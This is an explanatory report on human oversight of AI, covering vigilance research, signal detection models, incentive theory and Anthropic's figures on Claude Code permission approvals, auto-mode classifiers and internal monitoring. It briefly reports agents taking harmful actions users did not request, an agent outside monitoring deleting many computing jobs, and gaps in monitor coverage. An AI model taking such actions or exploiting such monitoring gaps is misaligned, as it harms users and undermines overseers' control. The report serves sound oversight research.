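# Do People Trained on Low-Stakes Practice Respond Reliably to Rare, High-Stakes AI Alerts?

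## What does the question mean, and what would count as a reliable response?

People watch over many machines that mostly run themselves, such as autopilots, nuclear reactors, baggage scanners and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) systems that sort job applicants or look for bleeding on a brain scan. An overseer monitors such a system and intervenes when it goes wrong. Overseers usually learn the job through exercises in which problems are frequent and expected, and mistakes do no harm. At work, a serious problem may come once a year, without warning, and a mistake may do great harm. How well skills learned in exercises carry over to work is a question of transfer, the psychologists' term for the effect of training in one setting on performance in another.

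*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs, and they intervene when professional judgement, a fixed criterion or the law requires it. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to give a person the role and train them for it, so somebody who happens to catch a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer. Oversight is effective if it makes harms from the system less likely or less severe. The definition grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre for computer science. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), adds that oversight typically happens while the system is running, and that the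 overseer needs access to the relevant facts and the power to change the outcome.

### Noticing a failure and judging an alert

A hypothetical company lets AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, change its software and move its files. A separate program scans the agents' actions and raises an alert when one looks suspicious. In this report, an alert is any signal from a machine or a colleague that the overseer may need to intervene. A reviewer reads each alert and decides whether to let the agent continue, stop it or ask a colleague. She has just finished a three-day course with sixty practice alerts, half of which contained a real problem. On the job she sees forty alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless.

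Her work includes two tasks that are easy to confuse. When the program raises an alert, it shows her where to look, and she has to judge whether the problem is real. But an agent may also copy customer records to the wrong server without triggering an alert, and then she catches the failure only if she is reading the logs and notices it. Langer and colleagues report that a working group at the Dagstuhl seminar made much the same distinction for job-matching systems, where people may find bad outputs through automated thresholds or manual checks.

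Gaube and colleagues break monitoring into steps: the right information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect the relevant cue in it and interpret that cue correctly. An alert does much of the detecting for her, but she still has to interpret the cue. A course built around practice alerts therefore trains her to interpret cues but gives her very little practice at finding them unaided, so a good score on it is weak evidence of how well she would catch silent failures.

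### What to measure

For either task, researchers can measure detection (whether the person notices the problem), judgement (whether she then decides correctly) and response time. A hit is a real problem that she acts on, a miss is one that she doesn't act on, and a false alarm is a harmless case that she treats as a problem. Researchers need to count false alarms as well as hits, because a reviewer who stopped every agent would never miss a real problem but would also stop all the harmless work.

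Response time means little without a deadline. If an agent needs four minutes to delete the backups, a correct decision in the fifth minute does no more good than a miss. Speed can also be a sign of alertness. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which people watched a pointer for odd movements and pressed a button whenever a light flashed. They were best at spotting the odd movements and avoiding false reports when they responded quickly to the light. Speed is a less reliable sign of alertness when people work through a queue of alerts, because the fastest way to clear the queue is to dismiss every alert unread.

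A person responds reliably if, on most occasions, they take the correct action on a real problem in time to matter, without also halting a large share of harmless work. Some failures to meet this standard have nothing to do with training. Gaube and colleagues point out that an overseer also needs the authority to intervene and an intervention that is feasible at that moment. A better course would not help a reviewer who judges an alert correctly but has no permission to stop the agent.

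### Four ways in which practice differs from the real event

The easiest difference to count between the course and the job is frequency, which includes both how many alerts the reviewer sees and what share of them are real. She sees more alerts at work than she did on the course, but perhaps one in ten thousand is real, compared with half in practice. This share is called the base rate, or prevalence. People tend to miss targets more often when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

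Stopping an agent on the course takes only a click, but at work it halts a job that colleagues are waiting for, and they will ask why. Gaube and colleagues count willingness among the things an overseer needs, and they list the economic and reputational harm from intervening among the factors that affect how feasible an intervention is. An exercise without those consequences tests neither willingness nor feasibility. Real stakes might make the reviewer more careful or make her hesitate, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

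How much people expect an alert is easy to confuse with how often they see one. A person who knows that a drill will take place this morning expects an alert even if she has not seen one for a month. After handling thirty alerts since lunch, a person may still not expect the next one to be real. Trainees nearly always know that they are in training, so they may expect alerts even when alerts are rare.

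The last difference is whether the problem resembles those the person practised on. Course designers can only write exercises about failures they have thought of, and AI systems can change while people oversee them. Gaube and colleagues mention models whose performance drifts over time and agents whose greater independence leads to new kinds of anomaly. The reviewer may have practised on thirty variations of a stolen password before encountering two agents that have begun to pass each other instructions.

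An exercise can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. Participants in an unannounced drill aren't expecting an alert, for example, but nobody's data is at risk. So calling training "realistic" means little without specifying in which respect.

### The vigilance decrement

Wartime radar work gave early evidence that training and high stakes do not guarantee detection. British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for the blips that marked German submarines. They had extensive training and every reason to do well, but they missed more signals the longer a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies volume on changes in workload. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev writes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that he aimed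 to find the best length for a shift.

In Mackworth's Clock Test, a pointer moves round a dial in regular steps and the observer reports the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Researchers call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it in Mackworth's experiments, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that ending a training course with an appeal to stay alert may not prevent the decrement.

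Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates two of the possible causes of a fall in detections: lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Suppose the amounts of evidence that a reviewer sees in harmless cases and in real problems form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks divided by the standard deviation of the curves. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer demands before acting. If she acts on 90 percent of real problems and 10 percent of harmless cases, her d′ is about 2.6. If she becomes stricter, and acts on 70 percent of real problems and 2 percent of harmless cases, her d′ is still about 2.6. She detects fewer problems because she demands more evidence, although she can still tell real problems from harmless cases as well as before.

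Researchers have argued since 1963 about which of these changes during a watch. That year, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers adopted a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they lost sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate suggest that observers may also stop attending for a while, and doubt that any one explanation fits every case. They also describe Craig's (1978) analysis of 30 studies, which found that people begin a session by overestimating how many targets there will be and report fewer as they learn the true rate. If so, part of the decrement comes from people correcting their expectations and has little to do with fatigue. The same could plausibly happen to the reviewer, whose course has left her expecting a real problem in half of all alerts.

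The most popular explanation holds that watching drains a limited mental resource. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls that account vague and qualitative at best. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, show how a more explicit model can work. Their participants saw columns of four three-digit numbers, a new column every 1.5 seconds, and pressed a key if the numbers seemed to come from a "signal" distribution, as they did on 20 percent of trials. In the model a participant lapses with probability λ and then guesses "signal" with probability *g*. Otherwise she estimates the column's average, with an error of typical size σ, and compares the estimate with a cutoff *c*. If signals have the higher average, the chance that she answers "signal" to a column with average *x* is

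P = λ*g* + (1 − λ) Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. However large *x* becomes, P cannot rise above 1 − λ(1 − *g*). During a lapse, in other words, a flagrant problem is as easy to miss as a subtle one, and practice on ever harder cases would do nothing about it.

Between the first and last four minutes of the task, participants lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often, but their estimates also became more precise. The net effect on their answers was modest. Performance has declined more clearly in visual tasks. In *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task*, people judged the position of a mark on a screen, and their detections dropped over time. In the model, this drop resulted from a stricter criterion, lapses and a change in guessing. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance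 Decrement*, tested 99 young adults and found evidence for a loss of sensitivity as well. The reviewer reads logs and weighs an agent's intentions, which is closer to the number task than to watching a radar screen. Her performance may therefore decline less than that of Mackworth's participants, though Gyles and colleagues describe the results of such cognitive tasks as wildly inconsistent.

*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment by Fisk and Schneider (1981) in which people practiced for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the watch. The result is hopeful, but it is hard to see how a course could do the same for AI failures, because several hundred of them are unlikely to look alike.

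### Trust in the machine, and lost practice

An overseer can fail without any lapse of attention. Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it has usually been right. After three thousand harmless alerts, a reviewer may stop opening the log attached to each one. Automation bias is following a system's wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning. The reviewer follows wrong advice if she accepts the program's "low risk" label despite contrary evidence in the log in front of her. She fails to act if she assumes that no alert means no problem, and so never looks for the failures the program missed, which is the other half of her job.

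Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation" describes a slower problem. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator the cases that the machine cannot handle. But the routine work maintained the operator's skill, so she is now less prepared for the difficult cases that remain. Gaube and colleagues cite Bainbridge and argue similarly that as AI systems become more capable, people have fewer occasions and fewer reasons to maintain the expertise needed to oversee them. A reviewer who used to write software by hand, and now only approves what agents write, loses practice in the same way. Her course has to replace that practice, and a single course at the start cannot do so for long.

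### The missing study

To test this directly, researchers would train people on harmless alerts about AI systems, then record how they responded to real, high-stakes alerts at work. No published study appears to have done this. The wider field of human oversight is also young. Langer and colleagues describe their seminar as an attempt to establish a science of human oversight, and Gaube and colleagues still list how to evaluate its effectiveness as an open question.

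The rarity of real alerts explains much of the gap. If one alert in ten thousand is real, a reviewer who sees forty alerts a day, 250 days a year, meets about one real alert a year. A researcher would need roughly 60 real alerts for each course, or about 120 reviewer-years in all, to distinguish a course whose graduates catch 90 percent of real problems from one whose graduates catch 70 percent, at the usual statistical standards (5 percent significance, 80 percent power). Even if reviewers caught ten real alerts in a row, their true miss rate could still be one in four.

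More data would not remove every difficulty. Failures that nobody notices leave no record, so the number of misses is uncertain. Researchers must not cause a real disaster to see who catches it. Several people may handle the same alert, which makes it hard to tell whose training is being tested. Gaube and colleagues examined the case of an AI hiring system with two overseers and found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them. The systems also change so quickly that the course and the agents would both be out of date by the time 120 reviewer-years had passed.

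This report has to rely on evidence from other occupations. Baggage screeners, pilots, control-room crews, clinicians and military warning officers also watch for rare, serious problems, and researchers have studied some of them for decades. Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued in their Dagstuhl talk, which Langer and colleagues summarise, that many of the "new" problems of AI oversight are not so new. Still, these jobs only partly resemble AI oversight. A screener knows what a knife looks like, whereas signs of trouble in an AI system may be probabilistic or may show only across many outputs. Findings about rarity can still apply to AI reviewers, because they depend more on how often targets appear than on what they look like. Evidence about unfamiliar failures has to come from settings such as cockpits and reactor control rooms, where operators also meet faults the manual doesn't cover.

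## Who oversees AI systems now, and how are they prepared?

Some people already do something close to the hypothetical reviewer's job, including programmers who approve the actions of coding agents, staff at AI companies who read alerts from automated monitors, and professionals who check AI advice in their own field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on the programmers and on its own staff. The figures are all self-reported, and some come from posts promoting a product.

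### Users who approve a coding agent's actions

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's behalf. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was built to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accept 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people who have clicked "approve" enough times stop looking closely at what they are allowing. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the approval rate at 97 percent.

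A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 percent of them. Anthropic grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but cites as further evidence that users approve commands out of habit that they reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, against 3 percent of single commands. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they would have done the job differently, so the gap doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

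In a controlled study described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

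The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the result, because even early in a session about five testers in six let the command through. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment where they may have assumed that nothing could go wrong. People who could lose their own files might check more carefully. The study shows how badly people can perform under practice-like conditions, but it doesn't show how much real stakes would help.

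Many users avoid the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate excludes commands that ran without a prompt, so people read an even smaller share of what agents do than the rate suggests.

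Anthropic does not report what share of requests are dangerous. The closest figure comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged and a model then graded for harm. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share among all sessions could be far lower. Users have no deadline, because the agent waits for an answer. The pressure comes from the number of decisions, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds a day, often in the middle of other work.

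These users can start without oversight training. Most of them are not overseers under the definition Gaube and colleagues propose, because nobody has assigned them the role or prepared them for it.

Anthropic has responded by taking most of the decisions away from users. It announced that from 14 August 2026 new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, which uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, to block risky actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier caught 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester study, but in an earlier Anthropic test it let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

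Auto mode changes the skills a user needs. If the classifier wrongly passes an action, no prompt appears, so the user has to notice the damage unaided. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They would be making the most consequential decisions with much less practice at reading commands, which is the situation Bainbridge described in 1983.

### Staff who review alerts from monitors

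Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes how the company monitors its employees' use of Claude Code. For more than 90 percent of employees, a Claude model checks at least a tenth of the agent's code edits and commands. It raises about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removes common kinds of false alarm, and a third step summarises what is left. An AI control researcher, who studies how to limit the damage from AI systems that may be untrustworthy, reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, or roughly one transcript for every 500 alerts.

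None of the alerts has proved serious by the report's standard, as neither the monitors nor the employees found an action that would contribute significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was looking for. Such actions may be very rare, or the process may miss them. Anthropic tested the first model on artificial attacks, and it caught 91 percent of 187 subtle ones. Anthropic did not test the second model, which screens out alerts, or evaluate how well its staff's follow-up investigations would catch a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.

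In the same report, Anthropic writes that when employees approve commands by hand, their review seems weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. Anthropic thinks the likely reason is that nearly all reviews turn up nothing malicious, so people grow less cautious. This explanation describes the low-prevalence effect, though Anthropic gives no measurement to support it.

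By August, researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's next report. One monitor checked a quarter of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2 percent of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in that thinly sampled traffic, ai.rud.is reports. Another agent ran outside the monitoring altogether and deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff learned of it from the deletions, because there was no alert for even a well-trained reviewer to respond to.

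Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Wider monitoring produces more alerts, and people cannot read them all. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet, a first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 75 years of full-time work.

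The monitoring is also offline, so the review comes after the agent has acted. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone can halt an output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behaviour over time and then retrain or redesign it. Reading 20 or 50 transcripts a week is systemic oversight. Anthropic publishes no time limit for reading a transcript, and even a quick reader could not stop an action that has already happened. Good results at this work would be weak evidence of how the same person would perform with four minutes to save the backups.

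### Professionals who check AI advice

A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a brain scan has spent years learning to read scans but may never have studied how the tool fails. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) distinguish domain experts, who can judge an output because they know the subject, from oversight experts, who have trained to detect AI failures. They note that the oversight role typically goes to one or the other.

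In their workshops, Faas and colleagues asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI model's grading of student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer if they read them all. Many tried to read every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought other approaches were better, such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases.

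Concentrating on borderline cases is a sensible use of limited time, but it works only if the AI's mistakes look borderline. A badly wrong grade could go unchecked if the AI gave it with high confidence. The workshops cannot show how often that happens, because the researchers were looking for ideas for better interfaces, not measuring how many mistakes participants caught or missed. The 20-minute limit also does not show how much time professionals get at work.

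Participants knew the subject but wanted a clearer understanding of their role and of how the AI reached its decisions, which a course could provide.

### Does the work wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the job itself erodes what people learned, which would make it harder to prepare them through training. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment.

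Someone has to watch an AI agent while it runs, because it can take damaging or irreversible actions and developers cannot list every failure in advance. Usually that person is the user, who is also trying to get work done. The agent produces plans, commands and reasoning faster than the user can review them, and most requests are routine. People handle routine decisions with quick rules of thumb and do not easily switch to slow analysis when a request needs it.

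Bainbridge's argument about lost practice can also be applied to AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that newcomers who delegate their work from the start may never learn the underlying skill.

The last step is a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers may end up rewarding confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has occurred.

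Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and temporary, because people learned how far to trust search engines and will learn the same about agents. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a long plan that is already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt.

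Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who think better explanations and logs will solve the problem. But they say that an explanation helps only a person who still reads critically, and that explanations can be wrong or be trusted too much. Better software also doesn't help an overseer who has been at the screen too long or lacks the expertise for the task.

The remaining objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems, and that laws and company policies call for oversight now. They also doubt that training on human preferences will produce them, because people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical.

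The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments support the claim that people over-rely on AI advice and can prefer systems that flatter them. Another study that the paper cites used electroencephalography (EEG) and found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent. The claim that overseeing coding agents is stultifying rests largely on developers' own reports of boredom and loss of attention. In another study, experienced developers used shortcuts, such as assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. None of this work, as Mitchell and colleagues describe it, follows the same overseers for months to see whether they catch fewer agent errors.

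Anthropic's tester study fills part of the gap, since it measured decisions and found fewer refusals in longer sessions. A break might reverse a decline within a session, but a loss of skill over a year is a different problem and would call for regular practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both breaks and regular practice, along with training in how to recognise one's own fatigue and errors planted in the agent's output, and call for research to evaluate such measures. If skill fades over months, a test on the last day of a course will overstate how well its graduates perform later.

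### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires both oversight and training. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that sort job applicants. Gaube and colleagues describe the purpose of this oversight as reducing the risks that remain after technical safeguards. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, applies more widely and requires companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy.

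The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments that entered into force that month postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

None of these three articles, as adopted in 2024, requires an overseer to prove she can catch a rare failure. An employer could plausibly count the reviewer's three-day course, with its sixty practice alerts, as training under Article 26. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether a person can realistically do it at each decision.

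Reactor operators in the United States have to prove much more. Only licensed operators and supervised trainees may operate the controls of a commercial nuclear reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules have long required candidates for a licence to pass a written examination and an operating test, which includes abnormal and emergency conditions on a simulator. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two years. Regulators can therefore see how operators handle simulated emergencies that most of them will never face at work.

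AI companies could not simply copy this arrangement. Engineers understand a reactor well enough to simulate many of its faults, and the plant changes slowly, but a coding agent can fail in ways that nobody has catalogued, and its developer may replace the underlying model within months. Even for reactors, passing the test shows only that operators can handle a rare fault when they are waiting for one. They know when the test will take place and expect something to go wrong within the hour, which makes it easier than noticing a fault on a quiet night shift after an uneventful year.

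## How should an overseer's decisions change when real alerts are rare and costly?

A reviewer trained to stop an agent whenever it seems more likely to be dangerous than safe may be far too strict or far too lenient at work. The right rule depends on how rare real problems are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Signal detection theory gives a way to calculate it.

### How much evidence is enough?

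Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that signal detection theory applies wherever people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. The reviewer must tell real problems from harmless cases using evidence that harmless cases sometimes produce too, such as an odd command in a log.

The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it occurs in real problems divided by how often it occurs in harmless cases. Suppose an agent opens the customer database at night in 20 percent of real problems and 1 percent of harmless cases, a likelihood ratio of 20. On the course, where half the alerts are real, an alert with this sign is real about 95 percent of the time. If only one alert in a thousand is real, an alert with the same sign is real about 2 percent of the time.

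Whether a 2 percent chance justifies stopping the agent depends on the stakes. If the problem is real, stopping gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss. If the case is harmless, stopping gives up the value of a correct dismissal and adds the cost of a false alarm. The reviewer should stop the agent when the first sum, multiplied by the probability that the problem is real, is larger than the second sum, multiplied by the probability that it isn't. Rearranging this gives a threshold, β, that the likelihood ratio has to exceed:

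β = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(value of a correct dismissal + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)],

where *p* is the base rate. The first bracket measures rarity and the second measures stakes. Each loss should go in only once. If losing the backups would cost $1 million, saving them avoids that cost, and counting it as a gain of $1 million as well would double the stakes.

When the evidence in the two kinds of case forms two bell curves of equal width, the threshold corresponds to a single point on the evidence scale. Put zero midway between the two peaks and measure distance in standard deviations. The peaks then lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a point *x* is d′*x*, and the best criterion is

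ln β / d′.

A positive value means that the reviewer should demand more evidence than the midpoint, and a negative value means that she should accept less.

### The same reviewer on the course and at work

Suppose the reviewer's d′ is 2 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only mistakes count. On the course, half the alerts are real and both kinds of mistake count equally, so β is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best criterion is the midpoint. With that criterion, she acts on 84 percent of real problems and 16 percent of harmless cases. In sixty practice alerts, she catches about 25 of the 30 real problems and stops about 5 of the 30 harmless jobs.

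At work she sees 10,000 alerts a year. Suppose one in a thousand is real, or ten a year. If she adjusts only for rarity, β rises to 999 and her criterion moves to 3.45. Her d′ is still 2, but her hit rate falls to about 0.7 percent, so she catches about one real problem every 14 years.

This would be the correct policy if a miss were no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 999 times as bad, the stakes exactly offset the rarity, so β returns to 1 and the criterion from the course is best. The table shows a year's work under each criterion, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit.

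| Criterion | Real problems caught, of 10 | Harmless jobs stopped, of 9,990 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, as on the course | 8.4 | 1,585 | 1,587 | 3,170 |
| Adjusted for rarity alone | 0.07 | 0.04 | 10 | 9,920 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reviewer who keeps the criterion she learned in the course does about 160 times as much harm as one who adjusts it for rarity. If a miss is 999 times as harmful as a false alarm, she does only a third as much harm as the reviewer who adjusts for rarity alone. That reviewer does barely better than one who dismisses every alert unread, which does as much harm as 9,990 false alarms. Her course score would be the same in both workplaces, so her employer needs to estimate the base rate and the relative harm of the two mistakes to know whether she has learned a good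 criterion.

*Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set their criterion badly because they misjudge the base rate, the consequences of their decisions, or how similar the two kinds of case are. A course like hers could encourage all three errors because it overstates the base rate, attaches no consequences to either kind of mistake, and may use practice problems that are easier to recognise than real ones.

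The course criterion will often feel wrong to the reviewer even when it is right. Only about 1 in 190 of the jobs she stops is dangerous. She stops about six a day, so she catches a real problem roughly once every six weeks. Her colleagues complain about the false alarms, but her misses may go unnoticed. *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* deals with how a criterion might be learned from the rewards that follow each choice. A reviewer who learned from her colleagues' reactions would start to require stronger evidence before stopping a job, even though her original criterion was correct.

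Scoring her on accuracy alone would also encourage her to dismiss alerts. She would be right 99.9 percent of the time if she dismissed everything, but only 84 percent of the time if she used the best criterion for when misses are very harmful.

Few employers could follow the formula at extreme stakes. If a miss were 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should stop about 90 percent of harmless jobs. She would do much better with greater sensitivity. With a d′ of 4 and a miss 999 times as bad as a false alarm, she would catch 98 percent of real problems and stop only 2 percent of harmless jobs. About 1 in 24 of the jobs she stopped would be dangerous. If she wrongly adjusted for rarity alone, she would still catch 61 percent of real problems, compared with 0.7 percent at a d′ of 2. Training people to distinguish real problems from harmless jobs therefore also reduces the harm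 from a badly placed criterion.

An employer can also make false alarms less disruptive by having the reviewer pause an agent for five minutes while a colleague checks the log, instead of cancelling its job. This reduces β, so the reviewer can act on weaker evidence. The basic model leaves out this option because it allows only two responses.

### What the calculation leaves out

*Beyond detection rate* explains that the simplest version of the theory places all the information for a decision on a single scale of evidence. An unfamiliar failure, such as two agents passing each other instructions, may not register on the reviewer's scale at all. Her sensitivity to that failure would then be close to zero, and she could catch most cases only by also stopping most harmless jobs.

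The calculation also treats her sensitivity and criterion as constant and leaves out the lapses in attention that Gyles and colleagues modelled. A more lenient criterion would not help her during those lapses.

Someone also has to supply the numbers for the formula. For a new kind of AI failure, the base rate may be uncertain by more than a factor of ten, and a reviewer who sees only a few real problems a year can learn little about the rate from experience. The formula still shows which way a wrong estimate would shift the decision. How far people actually shift their criterion when targets become rare has to be measured in experiments.

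The formula also assumes that the overseer already has the evidence. In practice she has to open the log and read it, and she may decide that this isn't worth the effort.

### What it takes to pay for a careful check

Suppose a careful check always reveals a failure if there is one, and takes the reviewer time and tedium she values at *e* dollars. If each case is a failure with probability *p*, and her only reward is a bonus for each failure she catches, checking is worth her while only if the bonus is at least *e*/*p*. When *e* is $1 and one case in a thousand is a failure, the bonus has to be at least $1,000. If the developer then makes the agent fail a tenth as often, the bonus has to be at least $10,000.

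In this simple case the employer's average cost stays the same, because a $10,000 bonus paid once in 10,000 checks still comes to $1 a check. But the reviewer might work for a year without earning a bonus, and the employer has to be able to tell when she has caught something.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon showed in "The Human-AI Contracting Paradox" (2025) that rewarding people for checking a highly accurate AI becomes very expensive if the employer can see only whether the final result was correct. In "Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox" (2026), Yin, Su and Li set out a more general model that includes this result as a special case.

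In this model an AI system produces a wrong answer with probability *p*. A worker chooses how much effort, *a*, to put into checking it, and the employer cannot observe her choice. If the AI is wrong, she finds and corrects the error with probability *q*(*a*), so the answer she submits is correct with probability

1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*a*)).

Suppose an overseer knows the error rate and the payment rule, cares only about her pay and how much effort she spends, and can't be paid less than zero. If the AI is wrong once in a thousand cases, perfect checking raises accuracy from 99.9 to 100 percent, so paying her for accuracy gives her almost the same income whether or not she checks.

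Yin and colleagues prove that if pay is proportional to the number of correct answers and the worker is indifferent to risk, her expected pay must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong and *C* depends on how much effort the employer wants. In one simple version of the model, her chance of catching an error, *q*(*a*), equals her effort *a*, and that effort costs her *a*²/2. If she earns *R* for each correct answer, she chooses *a* = *Rp*. To get her to catch 80 percent of errors, the employer must pay 8 units per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 800 units when it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. In both cases her effort costs her 0.32 units, and nearly all the pay is for answers that the AI got right by itself.

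As long as pay depends only on whether answers are correct, even more elaborate rules require pay that grows without limit as errors become rarer. Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers such rules, including random spot checks of ordinary answers and comparisons between workers. The minimum pay they prove is much lower, however. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. Cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent multiplies *C*/*p* by 100 but only triples the logarithm. A more elaborate rule might therefore be far cheaper than paying for each correct answer, although the theorem doesn't show that any rule achieves the minimum.

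These results depend partly on the assumption that pay cannot fall below zero. Otherwise, the employer could offer a modest wage and impose a very large fine for each error. The assumption is reasonable because few employees could pay for a deleted database, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence works partly like a fine. The model also assumes that there are no false alarms. Effort can correct a wrong answer but never spoil a right one, so the worker has no criterion to set and cannot err by being too suspicious.

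In the model, people reduce their effort when an AI seems reliable, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction, but also gave its predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Moehring and collaborators of hundreds of radiologists, who tended to underweight an AI tool's reading relative to their own judgement. Workers who simply copied the AI to save effort would not underweight it. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), incentives in this kind of work remain largely unexplored, so it is uncertain how closely real overseers behave as the model predicts.

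### Planted errors, fixed duties and professional norms

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately plant AI errors in a small share of tasks, ρ, and pay the worker a bonus *b* for each one she corrects. Her reward for checking then depends on ρ, which the employer chooses, instead of on the AI's own error rate. In the simple version of the model, she chooses *a* = ρ*b*. With planted errors in 5 percent of tasks and a bonus of 16 units, she again catches 80 percent of errors. The bonuses cost the employer an average of 0.64 units per task, however reliable the AI becomes. The employer also bears the cost of making the planted errors.

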